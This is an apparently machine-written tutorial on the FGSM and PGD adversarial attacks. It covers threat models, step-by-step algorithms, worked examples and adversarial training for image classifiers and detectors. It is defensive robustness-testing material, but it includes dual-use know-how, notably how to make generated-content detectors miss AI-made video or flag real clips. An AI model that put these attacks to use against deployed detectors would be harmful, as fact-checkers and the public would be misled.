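# FGSM and PGD as baseline attacks for testing image classifiers, image detectors and video detectors

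## What an adversarial attack tests and what its result means

An adversarial attack on an image model is a search for a small change to an input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called the perturbation, written δ. Ordinary accuracy is an average over typical inputs, whereas an attack looks for the worst input close to each one. Random trials are a poor substitute for that search because they can easily miss rare failures. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

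Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013 and found them with a computationally intensive general-purpose optimiser. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued that projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps, is the strongest attack possible using gradients alone.

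### Scores, loss and two gradients

An image classifier is a function f from pixel values to scores. A colour image of h by w pixels enters it as a list of 3hw numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, usually rescaled from the range 0–255 to the range 0–1. An image 224 pixels square is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. The network turns this list into one raw score z per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

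pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The predicted label is the class with the largest score.

The loss L measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. This loss is near zero when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0. For example, if a three-class model gives a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and fox, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the loss is 0.17. If a perturbation changes the logits to 2.5, 2.8 and 1, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.39, the loss rises to 0.95, and the predicted label changes to "dog".

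The gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers lists how fast the loss changes as each number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights θ and adjusts them to lower the loss, while the image stays fixed. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. The sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so anyone who can train a model can also attack it.

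Mądry and colleagues combined the attack and adversarial training in one formula, min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss L the most. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which fits the weights θ to attacked images so that the loss stays low even under the worst allowed perturbation.

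### The threat model

An attack result is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false because an attacker with no limits could replace the image with a different one.

An attack on a classifier can be untargeted or targeted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines both using C(x), the label that the classifier assigns to x. An untargeted attack aims for any label other than the correct one, C(x_adv) ≠ y, while a targeted attack aims for one wrong label chosen beforehand, C(x_adv) = y\*. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted goal is easier to reach, and most robustness figures use it. An untargeted search can still fail to find the best adversarial example. *Towards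 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as more efficient but often less accurate than running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and may have only the model's scores or labels for a limited number of queries. A transfer attack avoids the need for the target's gradients by computing adversarial examples on a substitute model and then using them against the target. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable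 Objectives* (2025) argues for white-box access on practical grounds, because it allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement.

One set of results from Mądry and colleagues shows how much the assumption matters. They attacked an adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

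| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy of the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unattacked images | 86.0% |

The network's accuracy under the same seven-step attack is 50%, 64% or 86%, depending on which model's gradients the attacker had. The 86% result alone would make the network look nearly immune to the attack.

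For images, the standard limit on an attacker is a budget ε for the change to any one pixel value. This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is its largest absolute entry. The images within this limit form the ℓ∞ ball around the original. One gray level is one step on the 0–255 scale, so a budget of 4/255 is 4 gray levels, and a value of 120 may become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker may change all values at once. Papers write this same budget as 4, 4/255 or 0.0157, depending on their pixel scale, so readers have to convert budgets to the same scale before comparing results.

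Goodfellow and colleagues motivated this limit with the precision of image files. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a perturbation whose entries are all smaller than that. The budgets in common use are larger and need another justification. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, allows 8 gray levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It uses these budgets on the grounds that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball.

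The main alternative to the ℓ∞ ball is the ℓ2 ball, which limits the Euclidean length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). The attacker can concentrate the change in one value or spread it across many. For example, RobustBench uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, whose images each contain 3,072 values. Within that limit, an attacker could change every value by about 2.3 gray levels or change a single value by half the range from black to white. Results under the two limits are not interchangeable, and most work on FGSM and PGD uses ℓ∞.

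### The problem an attack tries to solve

With the threat model fixed, a white-box, untargeted ℓ∞ attack is an optimisation problem for each image:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, state the attack problem with the budget as the only constraint. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require the result to be a valid image. Under both conditions, a pixel value of 254 with a budget of 4 can go down to 250 but only up to 255.

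The attacker wants to change the label, but the label jumps from one class to another and gives no direction to follow. The attack therefore uses the loss, which changes smoothly, as a substitute. Raising the loss does not always change the label. With K classes and the cross-entropy loss, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log K guarantees a wrong label, because some other class must then have a higher probability than the correct one. For ImageNet, log K is about 6.9, so a perturbation can raise the loss considerably between these two thresholds without changing the label.

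Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a network of practical size. Even at a budget of a single gray level, each of the 150,528 values in our example image has up to three settings, and the number of combinations to try has more than 71,000 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists expect none. FGSM and PGD therefore search by following the gradient from a starting point. They return one perturbed image, which may be far from the worst in the ball.

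A successful attack is stronger evidence than a failed one. It produces an adversarial example, which proves that the model can be fooled on that input, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the altered image. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example among the allowed perturbations, or there may be many that the search missed. An attack can therefore give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Certified methods, which prove robustness, give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues report that it is often far below the true value, especially when training did not involve certification.

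Measured robust accuracy can be much higher than the true value. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, on more than 50 models from 35 papers that had proposed them as robust. A version of AutoAttack that needs slightly more computation gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had claimed for all but one model. For 13 models, standard AutoAttack lowered the figure by more than 10%. Part of the difference comes from badly chosen attack settings, and part from gradient masking, where gradients vanish or point the attack in the wrong direction even though adversarial examples exist.

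### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images and the model classifies 920 of them correctly before any attack, for a clean accuracy of 92%. The other 80 count as errors and need no attack. The tester runs PGD with a budget of 4 gray levels on the 920, and the model still classifies 610 correctly. The robust accuracy under this attack is 610 out of 1,000, or 61%. The attack success rate covers only the attacked images, so it is 310 out of 920, or about 34%. Confusing the two measures makes a model look better or worse than it is, since the model still classified 66% of the attacked images correctly but only 61% of all images.

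The tester now has 310 adversarial examples and knows that the true robust accuracy on these images is at most 61%. A second attack may be weaker overall, leaving 630 images correctly classified to PGD's 610, and still break 40 that PGD missed. An image counts as robust only if it withstands every attack, so 570 remain and the upper bound drops to 57%. The lower bound is zero unless a certified method proves that some of the images have no adversarial example in the ball. If it proved this for 350 images, the true figure would lie between 35% and 57%.

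The 61% also applies only to this set of images. As an estimate for new images of the same kind, it has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points either way, in addition to any error from what the attack missed. It does not determine robust accuracy at a budget of 8 gray levels, except that accuracy there cannot be higher than the true value at 4, because the larger ball contains the smaller. It also does not cover other kinds of change, such as a rotation that changes many pixel values by more than ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ℓ∞ limit and similar limits match real threats poorly, but defend their use because the limits are exact and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. A model that withstands attacks within these limits may still fail under more realistic ones.

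The 61% figure is also not an estimate of accuracy in use. Most images that a deployed model receives have not been altered by an attacker, and an attacker without the weights may succeed much less often than the white-box attack.

### Two kinds of detector

The word "detector" has two meanings in this literature. An object detector draws labelled boxes around the things in an image, such as every car and pedestrian in a street scene. Because its output is a list of boxes rather than a single label, testers usually report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the boxes have the right labels and are in the right places. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) compares 61 object detectors by computing mAP between the boxes that each model predicts under attack and the true boxes. This mAP under attack is the counterpart of a classifier's robust accuracy.

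A generated-content detector estimates whether AI made or altered an image or video. It gives each input x a score s(x) and flags x as generated when s(x) ≥ τ, a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of generated inputs it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real inputs it flags. Lowering τ catches more generated inputs but also flags more real ones. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-generated political video, sets τ for a false-alarm rate of 5% because a fact-checker can follow up only a few false alarms.

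A detector has only two labels, so it can be attacked in two directions. Evasion makes it pass generated content as real, and framing makes it flag real content as generated. Suppose a detector flags 850 of 1,000 generated clips and 50 of 1,000 real clips. If only 400 of the 850 stay flagged under an evasion attack, the true-positive rate has fallen from 85% to at most 40%. If a framing attack pushes 300 of the 950 unflagged real clips over the threshold, the false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to at least 35%. These figures are bounds because a stronger attack could lower the true-positive rate or raise the false-alarm rate further. Both rates are needed, because a detector that flags everything withstands every evasion attack but can't distinguish real clips from generated ones.

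A threshold set on one collection of material can also produce different values for both rates on another. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that published detectors with a 5% target flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of real political clips before any attack. A tester therefore has to report τ, how it was chosen, and both clean rates on the test material, so that readers can distinguish errors caused by the attack from those already present.

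## FGSM: building an adversarial example in one step

FGSM replaces the attack problem with a simpler one that has an exact solution. Very close to an image x, the loss changes almost linearly with each pixel value. A small perturbation δ therefore changes the loss by roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of the change in each value times its entry in the gradient. If g is the gradient ∇ₓL at x and n is the number of pixel values, then

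L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ L(f(x), y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible while keeping every δᵢ between −ε and ε. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε, and if gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Each term then adds ε|gᵢ|, and the total predicted gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

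x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

The formula ignores the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient changes by the full budget, even if it barely affects the loss. This puts the result at a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the loss is highest at this corner if the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball.

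The tester runs the image through the model to compute the loss, backpropagates once to get the gradient, and uses it to alter the image. The tester then clips the altered image to valid pixel values and runs it through the model to see whether the label changed. The clipped image still solves the linear problem exactly, because each pixel moves as far as allowed in the direction that raises the loss.

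Implementations can differ on these details. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes clipping as optional, and its printed FGSM formula omits the sign function. A step coded from that formula would scale with the raw gradient, so it could use only a tiny part of the perturbation budget.

### Targeted and ℓ2 versions

A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label t, so the step goes against the gradient of that loss:

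x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), t))

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) sets the target class t to either a random class or the class the model gives the lowest probability for the original image.

Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker has a fixed Euclidean length to spend and should spend more of it where the gradient is larger. The best step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε:

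x_adv = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Here ‖g‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient, and the predicted gain is ε‖g‖₂.

### A linear example and the effect of dimension

Suppose a model has four inputs and computes the score w·x with weights w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1). It assigns class A when the score is positive and class B otherwise. The input x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3) has a score of 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.09, so the model assigns class A.

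With ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers the score by moving each input against the sign of its weight, so δ = (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The score changes by −0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) = −0.11 and becomes −0.02, so the classifier's output is class B. Of the 16 ways to move all four inputs by 0.1 up or down, only this one lowers the score by the full 0.11. An ℓ2 step of the same length, 0.2, would lower the score slightly more, by about 0.125, but it would change the first input by 0.16, exceeding the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

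A change of 0.11 is small, but an image has far more than four inputs. For n inputs with an average weight size of m, the score changes by εmn. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.01 and a budget of one gray level (ε = 1/255), the score changes by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of the correct class, this reduces a probability of 95% to about 5%.

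Random noise has much less effect because most of its contributions cancel. If every weight in this example has size 0.01, randomly moving each value up or down by one gray level typically changes the score by about 0.015. The attack changes the score 388 times as much, and 388 is the square root of the number of inputs.

### The 2014 experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM mainly on MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Their models included maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only near learned reference points.

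| Data | Model | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3s and 7s only | Logistic regression | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| MNIST | Shallow softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | Ensemble of 12 maxout networks | 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| MNIST | Shallow RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% on its mistakes |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% in the wrong labels |

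The logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% before the attack. FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation for this model because each component of the loss gradient has the same sign everywhere in the ball.

These budgets are large by current standards. On MNIST, 0.25 is about 64 gray levels, which Goodfellow and colleagues justified by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white and stay readable. The CIFAR-10 figure applies to rescaled data, so it does not convert directly to gray levels. For ImageNet, they gave no error rate, only an example in which a perturbation of one gray level changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned to a photograph.

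### Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but these components also let small changes add up across thousands of inputs, as in the example above.

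"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" gives two further pieces of evidence for its linear explanation of adversarial examples. When an MNIST image was moved further along the FGSM direction, the wrong labels covered wide, continuous ranges of ε rather than isolated pockets. The paper also tests adversarial images made for a maxout network on other models. On images that both models got wrong, a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong class as the maxout network 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for an RBF network. This fits the idea that different networks learn similar linear functions, which would also explain why transfer attacks work.

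The main objection comes from Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They found the formal argument unconvincing and constructed classes of images on which linear models have no such weakness. They observed that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on MNIST look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet. They proposed instead that the training images lie near a thin surface within the space of all images, and that the boundary between two classes can tilt so that it runs very close to that surface. A small step off the surface then crosses the boundary. They attributed strong adversarial examples in linear classifiers to overfitting, which tilts the boundary in this way.

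The dimension argument is incomplete because the original score w·x can also grow with the number of inputs. A change of 5.9 alters the label only if the original score was smaller than that.

A direct measurement also counts against the strict form of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and are exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located these regions along straight lines between images. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed more regions than a random direction. However, this count does not show how much the gradient changes at each crossing. FGSM can still work if most gradient signs stay the same, so its success does not settle why adversarial examples exist.

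### Where one step fails

FGSM takes its direction from the gradient at the original image and then moves the full distance. If the loss is nonlinear, this can overshoot. Suppose changing one pixel value by δ changes the loss by 2δ − 20δ², and the budget is 0.1. The slope at zero is 2, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, where the linear estimate of the gain is 0.2 but the actual gain is zero. The loss is highest at δ = 0.05, where the gain is 0.05. A multi-step attack can find this point by recomputing the gradient along the way.

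The same problem appears on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues found that the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 gray levels. A multi-step attack towards the least likely class fooled the model more than 99% of the time. Under the one-step version of that attack, an ordinary network's accuracy rose from 27.2% at 8 gray levels to 29.5% at 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, so the one-step attack must have missed adversarial examples at 16.

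Two other failures are now mainly of historical interest. They date from 2016 and 2017, when researchers trained large ImageNet models on one-step adversarial examples and tested them partly with one-step attacks.

Kurakin and colleagues found an effect called label leaking when they trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on a mixture of ordinary images and FGSM examples. The trained model correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered by 8 gray levels. They concluded that FGSM, which uses the true label to compute its step, leaves a simple pattern in the image that the model can learn to recognize. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the least likely class instead, and also with multi-step attacks. They therefore advised against testing with FGSM computed from the true label and suggested using the model's predicted label.

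This explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect in models trained on examples made without the true label. At some small budgets, the correlation between gradients was slightly negative, so a step along the original gradient could lower the loss and make the image easier to classify.

The second failure is robustness only to one-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, and it kept 73.9% accuracy under that attack with a perturbation of 16 gray levels. The multi-step version of the attack reduced its accuracy to 1.5%. Under multi-step FGSM, its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the 25.9% of a network with no adversarial training.

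*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained that a network can lower its loss on one-step examples in two ways. It can become robust to every perturbation within the allowed size, or it can mask its gradient by developing a sharply curved loss near each training image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction. Training on one-step examples rewards both outcomes equally.

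They tested this on the same kind of Inception v3 model with a budget of 16/256. The ordinary one-step attack caused a 26.6% error rate. Using half of the budget for a random step away from the image and the other half for a gradient step from there raised the error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient at the original image. One-step examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 model caused a 36.3% error rate on the target, more than those computed with the target's own gradients.

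One remedy was to train also on adversarial examples from other, fixed models, which the network being trained cannot weaken. This lowered the worst error rate under transfer attacks from 40.8% to 33.4%. The models trained this way remained vulnerable to white-box attacks that used many steps or started with a random step.

### FGSM as a cheap training attack

FGSM is still useful in adversarial training, where the attack has to run on every batch of images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it this way in 2014, cutting their maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86% to 90%.

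Training with N-step PGD needs N extra gradient computations for each weight update, while FGSM needs one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that FGSM training could make models robust to PGD with a small change. They started from a random point in the ball, took one signed gradient step, and clipped the perturbation back to the budget. They trained CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8 gray levels and tested them using 50-step PGD with 10 restarts from different random points.

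| Training attack | Starting point | Step size in gray levels | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Original image | 8 | 0.00% | 12.4 min |
| FGSM | Random | 8 | 44.01% | 12.3 min |
| FGSM | Random | 10 | 46.06% | 12.2 min |
| FGSM | Random | 16 | 0.00% | 12.1 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | – | 50.69% | 68.8 min |

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training with a random start matched the robust accuracy of earlier PGD-trained models, and they described it as equally effective. But their own PGD model, which used the same techniques to speed up training, scored 4.6 percentage points higher.

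The two results of 0.00% are examples of catastrophic overfitting, in which a model trained with FGSM suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, this happened around the 23rd pass through the training data. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone monitoring the training only with FGSM would have thought the model had become much more robust. Wong and colleagues recommend running five steps of PGD on a single batch after each pass through the data and stopping if accuracy suddenly drops. For the model trained with FGSM starting from the original image, stopping early preserved a robust accuracy of 38.86%.

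Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps because it exposes the model to a wider variety of perturbations, both inside the ball and at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety does not seem to be essential.

They proposed instead that the random start shortens the perturbation on average, which keeps it where the linear approximation is more accurate. With a budget of 8 gray levels and a step of 10, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7 reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while the full step of 8 reached only 36.35%. All three used early stopping. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*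 (2023) likewise found no catastrophic overfitting with a step of 4 gray levels.

The random start stops working at larger budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, it worked up to 9 gray levels, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point have different directions. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) simplifies GradAlign to just adding noise to the training image, and proposes this as a way to use larger budgets without extra computation.

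### Fine-tuning with FGSM

Catastrophic overfitting seems to be less of a problem when training starts from a model that is already robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, compared plain FGSM with 7-step PGD for fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new dataset. They started from two vision transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, already adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4 gray levels.

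They fine-tuned these models on five datasets: Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers102, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also compared four ways of fine-tuning, which update all the weights, only the final layer (linear probing), the bias terms and final layer (BitFit), or small added layers and the final layer (Adapter). The main test was 10-step PGD. The results for Swin-B on Caltech256 with a budget of 8 gray levels show the typical pattern:

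| Weights updated | Robust accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, FGSM training | Time, PGD | Time, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.24% | 50.13% | 810 min | 231 min |
| Final layer | 53.43% | 52.21% | 719 min | 140 min |
| Bias terms and final layer | 57.42% | 55.50% | 779 min | 200 min |
| Added layers and final layer | 57.78% | 56.86% | 796 min | 198 min |

Averaged across all five datasets, the robust accuracy of Swin-B models trained with FGSM was 0.39 percentage points lower than that of PGD-trained models at a budget of 4 gray levels and 1.39 points lower at 8. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively. For ViT-B/16 at 8 gray levels, robust accuracy was an average of 1.85 points lower with FGSM training. Zhao and Bagchi also ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images each from the dog and flower datasets and found average gaps of between 0.1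 and 0.5 points, which makes it unlikely that the FGSM-trained models were only resisting weak attacks.

Training with FGSM took about a quarter of the time needed with 7-step PGD. Each weight update with PGD needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the weights, while FGSM needs only two, one for each. FGSM saves a larger share of the time when only the final layer is trained, because updating the weights then takes little compute and the attack takes up most of the time.

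Catastrophic overfitting returned at larger budgets. When all of Swin-B's weights were trained, it began at 12 gray levels on Caltech256. At 16, the best robust accuracy was 24.45% with FGSM and 34.45% with PGD. With linear probing, catastrophic overfitting did not occur even at 32 gray levels, although robust accuracy there was only 5.01% with FGSM and 10.88% with PGD. Zhao and Bagchi suggest that updating fewer weights makes the model less able to develop the misleading gradients that Tramèr and colleagues described, but they did not test this directly.

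The fourfold saving counts only the compute for fine-tuning, not the compute used to make the original model robust. The evidence that fine-tuning is more stable than training from scratch is also indirect. Zhao and Bagchi found that FGSM training from scratch at 8 gray levels ended with almost no robustness to PGD, but they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, because training a transformer from scratch would have taken too much compute. Part of the difference could therefore come from the type of network.

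## PGD: building an adversarial example in many steps

FGSM moves the image the whole distance ε in one step, using the gradient at the original image, while PGD takes shorter steps of size α and computes a new gradient for each one. If a step takes the image outside the ℓ∞ ball, PGD moves it back to the nearest point in the ball.

### The algorithm line by line

The tester chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an untargeted attack on an image x with the correct label y then works as follows:

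1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value and clip the result to the range 0–1. This gives the starting image x₀.
2. Run the current image xₜ through the model, compute the loss for the label y, and backpropagate to get the gradient g = ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y).
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss: u = xₜ + α · sign(g).
4. Project u onto the ball, so that no value differs from the original image x by more than ε.
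5. Clip the values to the range 0–1. This gives xₜ₊₁.
6. Check the label that the model assigns to xₜ₊₁. If it is not y, the attack has succeeded and can stop. Otherwise, return to line 2 until the run has taken T steps.
7. If the run has failed, return to line 1 and start again from a new random point. The image counts as robust only if all R runs fail.

Lines 2 to 5 fit into one formula, where Π stands for the projection and the clipping:

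xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The gradient has to be computed at the current image xₜ. Mądry and colleagues print the formula with the gradient at x, without a step number. Code that follows this literally would move the image in the same direction at every step and, given enough steps, reach the same corner of the ball as FGSM.

The check in line 6 adds almost no computation, because the next gradient needs the same forward pass through the model. Only the last image of a run needs an extra pass. Even so, Doldo and colleagues report that the standard PGD implementations in three attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans and ART) omit the check and always run all T steps. Without the check, a tester who looks only at the final image can miss a successful attack, because a later step may restore the correct label.

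For a targeted attack, line 2 uses the loss for the chosen wrong label t, line 3 subtracts the step instead of adding it, and line 6 checks for t.

### Projection

In lecture notes from an MIT course, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, define the projection of a point as the nearest point in the allowed set, measured by Euclidean distance. The squared distance is a sum with one term per pixel value, and the ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. The nearest point therefore comes from clipping each pixel value on its own:

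Π(u)ᵢ = min( xᵢ + ε, max( xᵢ − ε, uᵢ ) )

For example, if a pixel value starts at 120, the budget is 4 gray levels, and a step takes the value to 126, the projection returns it to 124.

Lines 4 and 5 both keep each pixel value between a lower and an upper limit, so a single clip can replace them. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses such a clip. On the 0–255 scale, the clip's lower limit is the larger of 0 and xᵢ − ε, and its upper limit is the smaller of 255 and xᵢ + ε.

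Under an ℓ2 limit, both the step and the projection change. The step is the ℓ2 version of the FGSM step, with length α in place of ε:

u = xₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

The projection then computes the total perturbation δ = u − x. If its length ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every entry by ε / ‖δ‖₂; otherwise it leaves δ unchanged. For example, the perturbation (3, 4) has length 5, so a limit of ε = 2.5 shrinks it to (1.5, 2), which has the same direction. An ℓ∞ projection with the same limit would cut it to (2.5, 2.5) and change its direction.

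Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards never increases the magnitude of any entry of δ, so the image stays within the ℓ2 limit, although it may no longer be the exact nearest point.

The same step size α has very different effects under the two limits. An ℓ∞ step moves every value with a nonzero gradient by α, whereas an ℓ2 step moves the whole image an ℓ2 distance of α. If the ℓ2 step is spread evenly over an image of 150,528 values, each value moves by only about α/388.

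### Signed steps and the word "descent"

Each ℓ∞ step is an FGSM step with a budget of α, taken from the current image. According to Mądry and colleagues, a practical reason to use the gradient's sign is that it makes the step size easier to choose. The raw gradient can be thousands of times larger for one image than for another, but a signed step of one gray level is the same size for every image.

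PGD increases the loss L, so "ascent" would describe it better than "descent". The name follows the convention in optimisation of minimising a function by stepping against its gradient. Maximising L is the same as minimising −L, whose gradient is −∇L, so a step against that gradient is a step along ∇L. Mądry and colleagues therefore describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss. A targeted attack does descend, because it lowers the loss for the target label.

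### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two values, with changes δ₁ and δ₂ that must each stay between −1 and 1. The loss relative to the original image is

L = δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − δ₁δ₂

and the attack succeeds when L exceeds 1. The gradient is (1 − δ₂, 0.2 − δ₁). At the origin it is (1, 0.2), so both signs are positive and FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear estimate of the loss there is 1.2, but the product term takes away 1, and the actual loss is 0.2. FGSM fails.

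PGD starts from the origin here, to make the comparison direct, and uses a step size of 0.5.

| Step | Current point | Gradient | Signed step leads to | After projection | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.35 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.3) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.8) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.4 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.8) | (1.5, −1) | (1, −1) | 1.8 |

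The first step goes in the same direction as FGSM. After it, δ₁ is above 0.2, so raising δ₂ further would lower the loss, and step 2 lowers δ₂ instead. The loss is then exactly 1, which is not quite enough for the attack to succeed. The attack succeeds at step 3, where the projection has an effect for the first time, reducing δ₁ from 1.5 to 1.

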